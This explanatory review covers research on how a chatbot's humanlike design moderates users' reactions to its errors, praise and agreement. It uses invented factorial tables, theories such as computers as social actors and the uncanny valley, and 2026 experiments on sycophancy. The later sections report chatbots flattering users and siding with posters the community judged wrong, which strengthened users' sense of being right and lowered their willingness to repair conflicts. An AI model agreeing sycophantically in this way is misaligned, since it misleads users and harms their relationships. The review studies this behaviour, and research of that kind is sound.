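# Anthropomorphism as a moderator of human responses to AI

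## What it means for humanlikeness to change a response

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. People do this with pets, cars and chatbots. Many researchers study whether it makes people like or trust a machine more. A narrower question is whether it changes how people react to what the machine does, such as making mistakes, agreeing with them or remembering what they said last week.

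Two chatbots on a railway's website might both wrongly tell customers that a ticket is refundable. One is called Emma, writes warmly and wishes people a good trip, while the other has no name and gives only the bare statement. When customers find out the truth at the ticket office, their trust in the two chatbots may well fall by different amounts. It is hard to guess which would lose more trust. Perhaps people would forgive Emma as they would a friendly clerk, or the warmth may have led them to expect more.

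Published studies have found that humanlikeness can improve or worsen people's responses to a machine that makes mistakes. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a paper on medical chatbots, cites earlier work in which humanlike features made a chatbot seem more honest and made customers more willing to forgive its failures. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people trusted an error-prone robot less if it had first held a friendly, get-to-know-you conversation with them.

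Humanlikeness may affect trust in three ways that are easy to confuse. It may have an effect of its own, so that people trust Emma more whether the answer is right or wrong. It may carry the effect of something else, as it would if errors lowered trust by making a chatbot seem less like a person. The third possibility, moderation, is that humanlikeness changes the size of that other effect, so that the same error lowers trust in Emma more, or less, than it lowers trust in the plain chatbot.

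### What the designer sets and what the user sees

"Humanlike" can describe a product or a user's impression of it. Humanlike design is the features a designer chooses, such as a name, a voice or a warm tone. Perceived humanlikeness is how humanlike a person finds a system, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers conflate humanlike design with people's perception of human qualities. They cross design with perception in a grid of four cells. In two cells design and perception match, as when people credit a robot that has a face with a mind, or treat a machinelike robot as a machine. In the other two they differ, as when users read moods into software that nobody built to have any, or a carefully made face fails to suggest a mind. They write that the link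 is "neither guaranteed nor uniform". One of their examples is a robot with eyes that backs away when somebody approaches. One onlooker sees fear and another sees good manners, while a third, who knows that the robot doesn't see with its eyes, may attribute no human quality to it.

People differ in how much they anthropomorphize the same machine. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) called anthropomorphism surprisingly common but not invariant, and built a theory of when it occurs. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with the same model under the same instructions, then rate it from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and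 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Even so, a gap of 0.69 on a five-point scale is large for a chatbot whose design did not change.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the same team did change the design. The most humanlike version had a name, used slang and emojis, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. Ratings rose by 0.39, less than the gap between the two groups of countries. The rise was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan. With only about 100 people per version in each country, however, a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

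People hardly notice some humanlike features. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) built a chatbot that gave investment advice to 1,256 people, and independently varied its picture (a human photo or a computer), its name ("David" or a bot code) and its writing style (humanlike or machinelike). They then ran a manipulation check, which measures whether participants noticed the differences an experiment was meant to create. On a seven-point scale, the humanlike writing raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.290, the photo by 0.204 and the name by 0.007, which is effectively zero. The eight versions of the chatbot accounted for 1.6% of the variation in the ratings. Nearly all the rest came from the participants, the course of each chat and noise.

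The same data show that humanlikeness can appear to raise trust when a study uses participants' ratings of humanlikeness, but not when it compares designs. Trust did not differ reliably between the eight versions. Yet participants who found the advisor more humanlike also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust (in its competence) and 0.59 for affective trust (in its warmth and care). Reani and colleagues take this to mean that design affects trust through perception. That may be right, but people who liked the advisor for some other reason could also have rated it generously on everything. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a gain of 0.290 in perceived humanlikeness would raise affective trust by only about 0.12 on a seven-point scale, which is easy to miss.

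### Reading a table of four groups

A factorial experiment randomly assigns two or more factors in combination. The railway case is a 2 × 2 experiment because it has two factors with two levels each. The design is either plain or humanlike, and the answer is either correct or wrong. Accuracy is the AI attribute here, meaning the property of the system, other than its humanlikeness, whose effect on people is being studied. The attribute could instead be memory or agreement with the user. Excessive agreement is called sycophancy, as is flattery. Trust is the outcome, meaning what researchers measure in the person.

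The scores below are invented. Each of the four in the middle is the average trust, out of 100, in one group of users.

| Invented trust scores | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Humanlike chatbot | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 75 | 45 | |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. For the plain chatbot, trust is 70 after a correct answer and 50 after a wrong one, a difference of 20 points. For the humanlike chatbot, trust is 80 after a correct answer and 40 after a wrong one, a difference of 40 points. Each user sees one version and one answer, so these are differences between groups, not drops in any one user's trust. The interaction is the difference between the simple effects, 40 − 20 = 20, so the effect of a wrong answer on trust is 20 points larger when the chatbot is humanlike.

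Starting from the other factor gives the same interaction. Humanlike design adds 10 points when the answer is correct and subtracts 10 when it is wrong, and the difference between +10 and −10 is again 20. Which factor to treat as the moderator therefore depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. Accuracy has a main effect of 75 − 45 = 30 points, and design has a main effect of 60 − 60 = 0. A researcher who looked only at the averages would report that humanlike design does not affect trust, although it shifts trust by 10 points in opposite directions for accurate and inaccurate answers.

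*Interpreting the Results of a Factorial Experiment*, a textbook chapter by Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues (2023), uses a 1980 study of caffeine and verbal test scores as an example. Introverts scored higher than extraverts without caffeine, but lower after 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When the scores are averaged over personality, caffeine seems to have no effect.

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. In the invented table, humanlike design moderates the effect of errors. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, explain that moderators specify when an effect holds, and mediators how or why it occurs. They wrote the paper partly because psychologists often used the two words interchangeably,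 in one case within a single paragraph.

Confusing mediators with moderators is more than a verbal mistake when studying perceived humanlikeness, because the same rating can be either. In Baron and Kenny's scheme, a mediator results from the cause, whereas a moderator operates alongside it. Suppose researchers ask users how humanlike they found Emma only after the wrong answer about the refund. The error may already have lowered the rating, which would make the rating partly a result of the error and so a possible mediator. Comparing users with high and low ratings is then no longer a clean test of moderation. Randomly assigning users to a design avoids this problem, because nothing that happens in the chat can change which version they got. The drawback is that the design may have little or no effect on perceived humanlikeness, as with "David".

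### An effect can weaken, vanish or reverse

Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, distinguish partially attenuated, fully attenuated and reversed interactions. The shape of an interaction affects how large a sample a study needs. In the first table, a wrong answer from the plain chatbot led to a 20-point drop. With that result unchanged, the humanlike chatbot could have three other results.

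| Invented results for the humanlike chatbot | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Effect of the error | Difference from the plain chatbot's −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect weakens | 75 | 65 | −10 | 10 |
| The effect disappears | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| The effect reverses | 60 | 70 | +10 | 30 |

The first table can go under two of these headings. The effect of an error weakens from 40 points in the humanlike row to 20 in the plain one, while the effect of design reverses from +10 to −10. Anyone who reports that "the effect reversed" therefore has to say which effect they mean.

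The investment advisor study provides an example of a weakened effect in real data. Reani and colleagues found that users who perceived the advisor as more humanlike had more cognitive trust in it, and that users with more cognitive trust thought its advice was less risky. Perceived humanlikeness is the cause under study, cognitive trust is the mediator, and the user's self-rated financial knowledge is the moderator. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated, through cognitive trust, with a drop in perceived risk of 0.093 points among users with little knowledge and 0.060 points among those with a lot, so the effect was about a third smaller in the more knowledgeable group.

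*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an effect of the second kind. In an experiment with 120 people, a social chatbot made an error, and a web page, the same chatbot or an expert chatbot corrected it. Users who felt a stronger social connection to the chatbot changed their beliefs more after the correction, but only when the same chatbot delivered it. With roughly 40 people per condition, though, it is hard to tell whether the effect was absent in the other two conditions or just weak.

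An effect that is statistically significant in one group but not in another does not necessarily differ between the groups. In the investment study, perceived humanlikeness had a direct link with *higher* perceived risk, separate from the path through trust. The slope was 0.161 among knowledgeable users, which was significant, and 0.042 among the least knowledgeable, which was not. But the interaction term, which tests the difference between the slopes, was not significant, so the result does not establish that the link depends on users' knowledge.

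In the most dramatic pattern, humanlikeness reverses an effect. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes an experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence when the chatbot was humanlike, but less when it was machinelike. Advice to make a chatbot warmer would therefore suit only the humanlike one.

Methodologists disagree slightly about which pattern should impress people most. Baron and Kenny suggest in a footnote that a shift from a strong effect to none may be more impressive conceptually than a reversal, even though the reversal is statistically stronger. Reversals, however, are harder to explain away. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show that an effect can seem to weaken merely because scores in one group have reached the end of the scale. A reversal does not have this weakness because, as Garcia Marques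 (2014) recounts, Geoffrey Loftus showed in 1978 that one can interpret it without knowing exactly how the scale relates to the feeling behind it.

### Why a chatbot's maker should care

Trust is one of five outcomes that come up again and again in this research:

- trust, the belief that the system is able and well-meaning;
- judgment, what the user concludes about the matter in hand;
- reliance, what the user does with the system's advice, whether that is following it, checking it or ignoring it;
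- attachment, an emotional bond with the system;
- satisfaction, how pleased the user is with the exchange.

Different responses to AI need not change together. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, self-correction was the only strategy that corrected the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility, so a correction can improve a user's judgment and still reduce trust. Even a single outcome, such as trust, can have parts that change differently. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* cites research in which friend-like chatbots gained affective trust quickly, while servant-like ones earned trust over time by doing the job well. An interaction found for one outcome is therefore weak evidence of an interaction for another.

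Suppose the railway has to decide whether to keep Emma. It can't decide on the chatbot's character and its accuracy separately, because in the first invented table the effect of humanlike design depends on whether the answers are correct. A pilot test in which Emma answered everything correctly would show a gain of 10 points but not the loss after errors. The main effect of zero, on the other hand, understates the benefit of a chatbot that is wrong less often than in the experiment, where half the users got wrong answers. If the real chatbot is wrong one time in twenty, humanlike design adds 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points on average. This calculation treats each answer separately, although real customers remember earlier ones. The company can work out the average only if it knows the simple effects and its own error rate.

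A safety assessor would interpret these patterns differently from the sales department. If errors reduce customers' trust in Emma less than they otherwise would, the sales department sees loyalty. To the assessor, it may mean that customers still trust a source that has just misled them. Some loss of trust after an error is desirable, and if the effect disappears altogether, wrong answers no longer put customers on guard.

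The remedy also depends on the pattern. If humanlike design moderates the effect of errors, making Emma less humanlike will change how much an error reduces trust. If the design only has its own effect on trust, making Emma less humanlike will shift trust by the same amount after right and wrong answers, so an error will reduce trust as much as before.

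## Theories that predict an interaction

Theories of how people respond to humanlike machines make conflicting predictions about whether Emma, the railway's warm chatbot, would lose more trust than the plain one after the same mistake. They also differ on praise. Some predict only that humanlikeness has an effect of its own, and need an extra assumption to predict moderation.

### Computers as social actors

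The "computers are social actors" theory holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking about it. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) illustrates one such rule, politeness, with a phone call. If Reeves or Nass called a reader to ask how she liked the book, she would probably say it was fine. She might be less positive with a different caller.

Clifford Nass and colleagues published a test of this rule on computers in 1994. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on that same machine, others on an identical one in another room. Those who stayed at the same machine rated it higher, as if to be polite to it, even though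 it had no face or voice and the program never used the word "I".

In this explanation, a machine gives off cues that people normally get from one another, such as language, a voice or a role like teacher. The cues call to mind a script, which is a person's stored knowledge of how that kind of encounter usually goes. The person then follows the script without working out whether it suits a machine. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) add in *Building a Stronger CASA* that cues alone are not enough, because the machine must also seem to be the source of the message and not just a channel for somebody else's.

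None of this requires the user to believe that the computer is a person. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their findings, but they used the word to mean a sincere, considered belief that a thing has human characteristics. *Anthropomorphism of computers* objects that people might also attribute human qualities to a computer without reflecting on it. If so, a user can respond mindlessly to Emma and also tend to see it as humanlike, and it makes sense to ask whether one strengthens the other.

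If social cues set off social responses, more cues may produce stronger responses. Praise from Emma would then please users more than the same praise from the plain chatbot, and blame from Emma would hurt more. This prediction of moderation requires the response to grow gradually with the number of cues, rather than appear in full once there are enough. Nass and Moon wrote that an object needs "enough cues" to get a social response, which suggests a threshold, and *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that minimal cues were enough. If the threshold were two cues, an experiment that compares a machine with one cue to a machine with three would find a large interaction, and an experiment that compares three cues with eight would find none. A chatbot that answers in fluent sentences, as nearly all now do, may be past the threshold even without a name.

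Lombard and Xu (2021) propose in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* that, other things being equal, people respond more socially to a technology whose cues have more human characteristics. They also rank the cues. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape should each be enough alone to evoke a social response, whereas the effect of language depends on the wording. This ranking implies that a recorded human voice should strengthen the effect of flattery, but it did not in the trivia-game experiment reported in *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010).

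Many of the early experiments can't test whether social responses to machines are all-or-nothing or grow stronger as the machine becomes more humanlike. Schechtman et al. describe the method behind them as taking a robust finding from social psychology, replacing one of the people with a computer, and showing that the results are similar. This can show that a social rule extends to machines, but showing that the rule applies more strongly to a humanlike machine requires at least two machines that differ in humanlikeness.

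Experience may also weaken the whole effect. When Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with many more participants, the difference disappeared, though some participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data and so given polite answers on both. *One size fits all?* likewise found that people did not show robots the consideration they show humans. Reeves and Nass had expected the effect to withstand experience, because the human brain evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly people, behaved socially, and has had no time to develop a separate way of treating talking machines.

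Gambino and colleagues suggest that people have learned separate scripts for machines, which they follow just as unthinkingly. Someone who has used chatbots for years would treat Emma as a chatbot rather than a clerk, and the humanlike manner would do little to change the effect of praise or mistakes.

### Who sees a person in the machine

Reeves and Nass expected everybody to respond socially. The three-factor theory in *On seeing human* explains why two people can see the same machine differently. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar, and it seems to fit better the more the thing resembles a person. The other two factors are motives. People want to explain and predict what happens around them, and an erratic machine seems easier to predict once they credit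 it with intentions. They also want company, and a lonely person may find some in a chatbot.

The theory explains where perceived humanlikeness comes from, but not how it changes the effect of an error or a compliment. It therefore predicts an interaction of that kind only when combined with a theory of humanlikeness's consequences. Combined with the social-actors account, it predicts that lonely passengers will be more susceptible to Emma's compliments because they see more of a person in the chatbot. But a lonely passenger may enjoy any compliment more, whatever its source, so finding that loneliness strengthens the effect of praise would not show that humanlikeness does.

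The theory also poses a problem for research on errors. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) argues that people attribute minds to others because they want to get on with friends and need to predict what enemies will do. By the same logic, a chatbot could seem more humanlike because it is pleasant or because it goes wrong. Harris (2020) writes that people are more likely to anthropomorphize things that don't work as intended, because blaming the fault on the thing's mind lets them keep a sense of control. If that is right, the wrong answer about the refund could make Emma seem more humanlike, and perceived humanlikeness would then mediate the error's effect.

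Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, combine the three-factor theory with the social-actors account and also propose a mediation model. In their model, people who see an AI system as humanlike tend to like it, those who like it find its replies more supportive, and those who feel supported report a stronger need to belong. The desire for company is therefore a result of anthropomorphism in this model, whereas in the three-factor theory it is a cause. The team surveyed students only once, so the study can't establish the direction of causation.

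### Errors: disappointment or forgiveness

The theories contradict one another about errors. In one view, users expect humanlike ability from a humanlike system, so when it fails, it falls further short of their expectations and loses more of their trust. Psychologists call this mismatch an expectancy violation. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) gives it as one reason why too much humanlikeness can backfire.

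The argument has a gap, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose users expect service worth 50 points from the plain chatbot and 70 from Emma. A correct answer is worth 90 and a wrong one 10, and users react to the difference between what they got and what they expected.

| Invented reactions | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +40 | −40 | −80 |
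| Emma | +20 | −60 | −80 |
| Plain chatbot, if shortfalls count double | +40 | −80 | −120 |
| Emma, if shortfalls count double | +20 | −120 | −140 |

In the first two rows, Emma scores 20 points lower than the plain chatbot after both wrong and right answers, because a wrong answer falls further short of high expectations and a right one exceeds them by less. This is an effect of humanlikeness alone, with no interaction. An interaction appears only when each point of shortfall counts double. So expectancy violation predicts that errors do more damage to a humanlike system only if people mind a disappointment more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise. This is plausible, but an experiment that compared the two chatbots only after errors wouldn't show whether there was an interaction or only an effect of humanlikeness.

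The rival idea is that people forgive a humanlike partner more readily, because they know that other people make mistakes and usually mean well. Someone who sees Emma as a sort of clerk may make the same allowance, whereas someone who sees a mere machine may take a wrong fact as a fault that will presumably recur. The error should then harm people's opinion of Emma less if they see her as humanlike. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which people preferred robots that occasionally made the wrong gesture to robots that always made the right one. That result fits the idea, although a wrong gesture is harmless, unlike an error that leaves someone paying for a worthless ticket.

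Both processes could occur in the same person. Expectations mostly concern what a system can do, and forgiveness concerns what it intended, so an error might damage trust in Emma's competence more than usual and trust in its goodwill less. If researchers measure only general trust, the two effects could cancel out, and an interaction of zero would look like evidence that neither exists. Repeating the error might help to separate them. Users expect less after one wrong answer, so the next should disappoint them less, but they also tend to become less forgiving as errors recur.

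### Attributing a mind, and then a motive

Blame, like forgiveness, depends on intentions. A clerk who gives the wrong departure time may have been careless or even dishonest, whereas a departure board that shows the wrong time is just broken. Theories of mind perception (crediting something with thoughts, feelings and intentions) build on this difference. According to *Social Cognition Unbound*, seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable for its actions.

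The reasoning is that humanlike cues suggest intentions, so users think the system meant the outcome or should have prevented it, and they blame the system more for harm and credit it more for help. Lombard and Xu cite findings that fit parts of this reasoning. People attribute more intention to robots that look more human, and feel less responsible for a joint task when their robot partner is humanlike.

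If people blame Emma more after harm and credit Emma more after help, the gap between their responses to good and bad outcomes would widen, as expectancy violation also predicts. But a passenger who attributes a mind to Emma may also decide that Emma meant well and forgive the error. Mind perception therefore predicts more blame for errors that look careless or deliberate, but not necessarily for honest mistakes. An experiment that varies only humanlikeness and accuracy, and leaves participants to guess the motive, could find an effect in either direction. Low blame also does not imply trust, since a passenger may not blame the plain chatbot at all and still never use it again.

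Once people attribute intentions to a system, they can also suspect it of having a motive for being nice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) apply this idea to sycophantic chatbots. In their example, a chatbot starts with a balanced view of driverless cars, but when the user objects to them, it praises the objection as wise and abandons its balanced view.

Sun and Wang suggest that the effect of one friendly cue depends on which others accompany it. Users may take a chatbot's agreement alone as sincere, especially when it matches what they expected. If the chatbot also compliments them, the excess friendliness makes them examine its behavior more closely. Past some threshold, behavior that seemed genuine begins to look like a tactic. Users then draw on persuasion knowledge, meaning what they know about how others try to win them over, and trust the chatbot less.

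The social-actors account predicts the opposite. If warmth strengthens social responses, agreement should increase trust more for a warm chatbot than for a neutral one. If warmth and agreement together arouse suspicion, agreement should increase trust less for the warm chatbot, or even reduce it. Because existing theories conflict, Sun and Wang posed a question on this point instead of a hypothesis, and their experiment supported the suspicion account. However, they varied praise and tone, so extending their result to a human name or voice requires assuming that these count towards the threshold in the same way.

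A threshold can also explain either result, since researchers can place the system below it if warmth helps and above it if warmth hurts. To test the idea, they have to measure suspicion directly or specify the threshold in advance.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people's liking for robots depends on how humanlike the robots are. As Alipour and colleagues describe it, people feel more affinity for a robot the more humanlike it becomes, until it is almost but not quite human. The robot then seems eerie and affinity drops sharply, a drop called the uncanny valley. Affinity recovers only when the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a real person.

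A curved relationship between humanlikeness and liking means that the effect of adding humanlikeness depends on how much there is already. This is not in itself an interaction between humanlikeness and something else, but it implies one for any attribute that makes a system more humanlike. Suppose that liking is 30, 50, 70, 20 and 90 at humanlikeness levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and that remembering the user's last conversation adds 20 points of humanlikeness. Adding this memory to the plain chatbot raises its humanlikeness from 20 to 40 and increases liking by 20 points, while adding it to Emma raises her humanlikeness from 60 to 80 and reduces liking by 50.

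An experiment with two versions of a chatbot can't detect such a curve, since a straight line fits any two points. Humanlikeness could appear to help, hurt or do nothing, depending on which two levels the researchers picked. Alipour and colleagues report stricter requirements from methodologists: at least five levels from artificial to human (others accept three), separate ratings of how humanlike each level is, a direct measure of eeriness, and a dip between 50% and 100% humanlikeness. Mori's examples included corpses and zombies, which people may find unpleasant simply because they suggest death.

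Evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed, and most studies of its effect on trust used still images or hypothetical scenarios. It is also unclear what "almost human" would mean for a chatbot that only writes.

Lombard and Xu argue that the uncanny valley is compatible with the theory that people treat machines as social actors, because eeriness is a strong response to something humanlike. But if attraction and revulsion both count as support for the theory, fewer results can count against it.

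### What would count against each theory

In the table, "larger" means the attribute affects users more when the system is more humanlike. The theories predict opposite signs in two places. Expectancy violation and forgiveness disagree on errors, and social actors and suspicion disagree on praise and agreement.

| Theory | AI attribute | Predicted change as humanlikeness rises | Observation that would count against it |
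|---|---|---|---|
| Social actors | Praise, politeness, blame | Larger effect, if cues work like a dimmer | The effect stays the same across clearly different levels of humanlikeness |
| Three-factor theory | None; it predicts who sees humanlikeness, and when | No direction without a second theory | Loneliness and unpredictable behavior leave perceived humanlikeness unchanged |
| Expectancy violation | Errors | Larger loss of trust, if shortfalls weigh more than surpluses | Users expect no more of the humanlike system beforehand, or the error costs both systems the same |
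| Forgiveness | Errors | Smaller loss of trust | Users credit the humanlike system with better intentions but excuse it no more |
| Mind perception | Harmful and helpful outcomes | More blame and more credit | Users attribute more intention but no more blame or credit |
| Suspicion from accumulated cues | Agreement combined with warmth | Smaller gain in trust, or a loss | Agreement gains at least as much trust with warmth as without it, even when both are strong |
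| Uncanny valley | Any attribute that adds humanlikeness | A gain for machinelike systems, a loss for almost human ones | Liking rises without a dip across five or more separately rated levels |

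## Experiments on agreement and praise

The social-actors and suspicion accounts differ on whether a warm chatbot gains more from agreeing with people than a neutral one does. In two experiments published in 2026, agreement helped a warm chatbot's reputation less than a neutral one's. One of the experiments also measured how agreement changed people's view of their own conduct, and the chatbot's warmth made almost no difference to that effect.

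### A chat about driverless cars

Sun and Wang had 224 Americans chat with one of four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about driverless cars, for just under six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinion on it was split, with 45% of people in a pretest in favor and 40% against. Every agent opened with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's view. The agreeing agents then took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and skeptics only the risks, while the balanced agents kept presenting both.

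Sun and Wang crossed this with the agent's manner. The complimentary agents were warm and encouraging and used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The neutral agents avoided praise and emotion and used a professional tone.

Afterwards participants rated the agent's authenticity by judging whether it seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. Higher scores mean more authentic.

| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Balanced agent | Agreeing agent | Effect of agreeing |
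|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |
| Complimentary manner | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Effect of compliments | +0.32 | −0.54 | |

The interaction is −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86 points, which is statistically significant (F = 4.58, p = 0.033). If manner did not change the effect of agreeing, chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about one time in thirty. Averaged over the two manners, agreeing had almost no effect on authenticity.

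There is better evidence that manner changes the effect of agreeing than that agreeing hurts the complimentary agent or helps the neutral one. Sun and Wang call the difference between 4.03 and 3.55 significant, but with their standard errors of about 0.2 per mean, the true effect could plausibly lie between −1.0 and +0.1. The gain under the neutral manner is no more certain.

Sun and Wang also conclude that agreeing lowered trust in the complimentary agent, but they tested a narrower claim. They estimated agreement's indirect effect on trust through authenticity, which was lower for the complimentary agent than for the neutral one by 0.16 points for cognitive trust, 0.14 for affective trust and 0.12 for the intention to keep using the agent. They report no test of whether agreement affected the trust ratings themselves differently for the two agents.

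Agreement also increased trust in other ways. The agreeing agents provoked less reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when somebody seems to be pushing them, which raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points. The loss through authenticity was smaller. If an interaction of 0.86 points in authenticity translates into 0.16 points of cognitive trust, one point of authenticity corresponds to about 0.19 points of trust. The complimentary agent therefore lost roughly 0.09 points of trust by seeming less authentic when it agreed, and gained roughly 0.25 by provoking less reactance. Combining figures from separate models is crude, but it makes me-too agreement look less harmful to the complimentary agent than the paper's headline suggests.

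Participants' comments fit the suspicion account. Of the roughly 56 people who got the complimentary agreeing agent, 26 expressed skepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who got the neutral agreeing agent thought it had agreed because of his arguments: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

Sun and Wang also tested whether the neutral agent's agreement did more to entrench people's opinions. They asked participants about driverless cars before and after the chat, and counted how many of those with a positive or negative opinion kept or strengthened it.

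| Opinion kept or strengthened | Balanced agent | Agreeing agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | 57.1% | 72.9% | +15.8 points |
| Complimentary manner | 60.4% | 67.9% | +7.5 points |

The pattern matches the authenticity ratings, but it is very weak evidence. With about 50 people per group, the difference between 15.8 and 7.5 has a margin of error of about 26 points, and Sun and Wang report no significance test for these rates. The average change they report was slightly smaller with the agreeing agents (0.40 and 0.34) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both), and opinions across the whole sample did not shift significantly.

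This experiment varied the agents' manner through praise and warmth, which are only part of humanlikeness. The complimentary manner raised ratings of social presence, which include a sense of human contact, from 3.56 to 4.10, but participants barely noticed the difference in manner when asked about it directly. The neutral agents were also more formal, so formality may explain part of the result. Praise is also a form of sycophancy, so the experiment tests the combination of two ways of pleasing the user as much as it tests the combination of agreement and humanlikeness.

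### Advice about family quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement in advice about conflicts with other people, where it can do more damage. To measure how common it is, they first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

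In study 2a, 804 Americans each read one of four such posts and imagined having written it. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the day. Participants then read an AI reply saying either that they were in the right or that they were in the wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the agreeing replies. The researchers then had it turn each one into a critical reply based on the Reddit users' arguments, and rewrite every reply in the tone of a close friend. The warm versions of the pregnancy replies begin "Hey there", and the critical one ends with a promise of support and a heart emoji. The warm tone is closer to humanlike design than Sun and Wang's compliments are, because here the compliments to the user were already part of the agreement, and the agreeing reply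 calls the man thoughtful even in the neutral style.

After writing a message to the other person in the quarrel, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict by apologizing, making amends or changing their behavior. They also rated the AI on performance trust (the belief that it is capable and dependable) and moral trust (the belief that it is truthful, considerate and genuine).

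Under the neutral style, agreement raised people's sense of being right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34. The table compares these effects with those under the warm style, calculated by adding the interaction to each neutral effect.

| Outcome | Effect of agreement, neutral style | Effect of agreement, warm style | Interaction (95% interval) |
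|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being right | +2.07 | +2.00 | −0.07 (−0.51 to 0.38) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 | −0.21 (−0.65 to 0.22) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 | −0.63 (−1.16 to −0.10) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 | −0.38 (−0.84 to 0.07) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 | −0.42 (−0.90 to 0.05) |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 | −0.57 (−1.14 to 0.00) |

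The 0.61-point gain in moral trust is for the non-warm style alone. In the warm style, agreement had essentially no effect on moral trust in the AI (−0.02 points). The raw averages show a gain of 0.29 points across both styles together, about halfway between these two figures.

These figures come from the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. The journal article gives the interaction on moral trust as −0.57, with an interval from −1.14 to 0.00. The preprint gives the same figures for willingness to use the AI again, so one version has probably mixed up two rows. According to the journal article, style affected only moral trust after correction for testing several outcomes. Still, all four ratings of the AI moved in the same direction, and agreement lost most of its benefit on each.

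The suspicion account explains only part of this. Compared with the neutral style, warmth raised moral trust by 0.41 points when the reply was critical and lowered it by 0.22 when the reply agreed. Most of the interaction therefore comes from the increase in trust for critical replies. The wording may have helped, because the warm critical reply about the pregnancy opens by saying how important it is to "be honest with you, as a friend would". This is close to an explicit appeal for moral trust, and the neutral critical reply contains nothing like it.

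In study 2b, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues used only the neutral replies and told participants that either an AI or another person had written them. In one respect this tests humanlikeness more strongly than any change in tone, because half the participants were told that the adviser was human. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by 0.56. But it did not significantly change participants' sense of being right or their willingness to repair, nor did it significantly moderate the effect of agreement on either.

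In study 2b, agreement had larger effects on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. For each additional point of perceived objectivity, agreement increased participants' sense of being right by an extra 0.72 points and reduced their willingness to repair by an extra 0.52. This would complicate efforts to make chatbots safer by making them less humanlike, because users may take a machinelike adviser for a neutral one. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so their ratings may partly result from being convinced by it. The source label, which the researchers assigned at random, showed no such amplifying effect.

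### What agreement is compared with

The two experiments found interactions in the same direction, but they have little else in common.

| | Sun and Wang | Cheng and colleagues, study 2a |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 224 | 804 |
| Task | Chat live about driverless cars | Read one reply about an imagined quarrel |
| Alternative to agreement | Both sides of the argument | A verdict that the user was wrong |
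| Warm manner | Praise and encouragement | The informal tone of a close friend |
| Outcome with the interaction | Authenticity | Moral trust |
| Size of the interaction | −0.86 | −0.63 |

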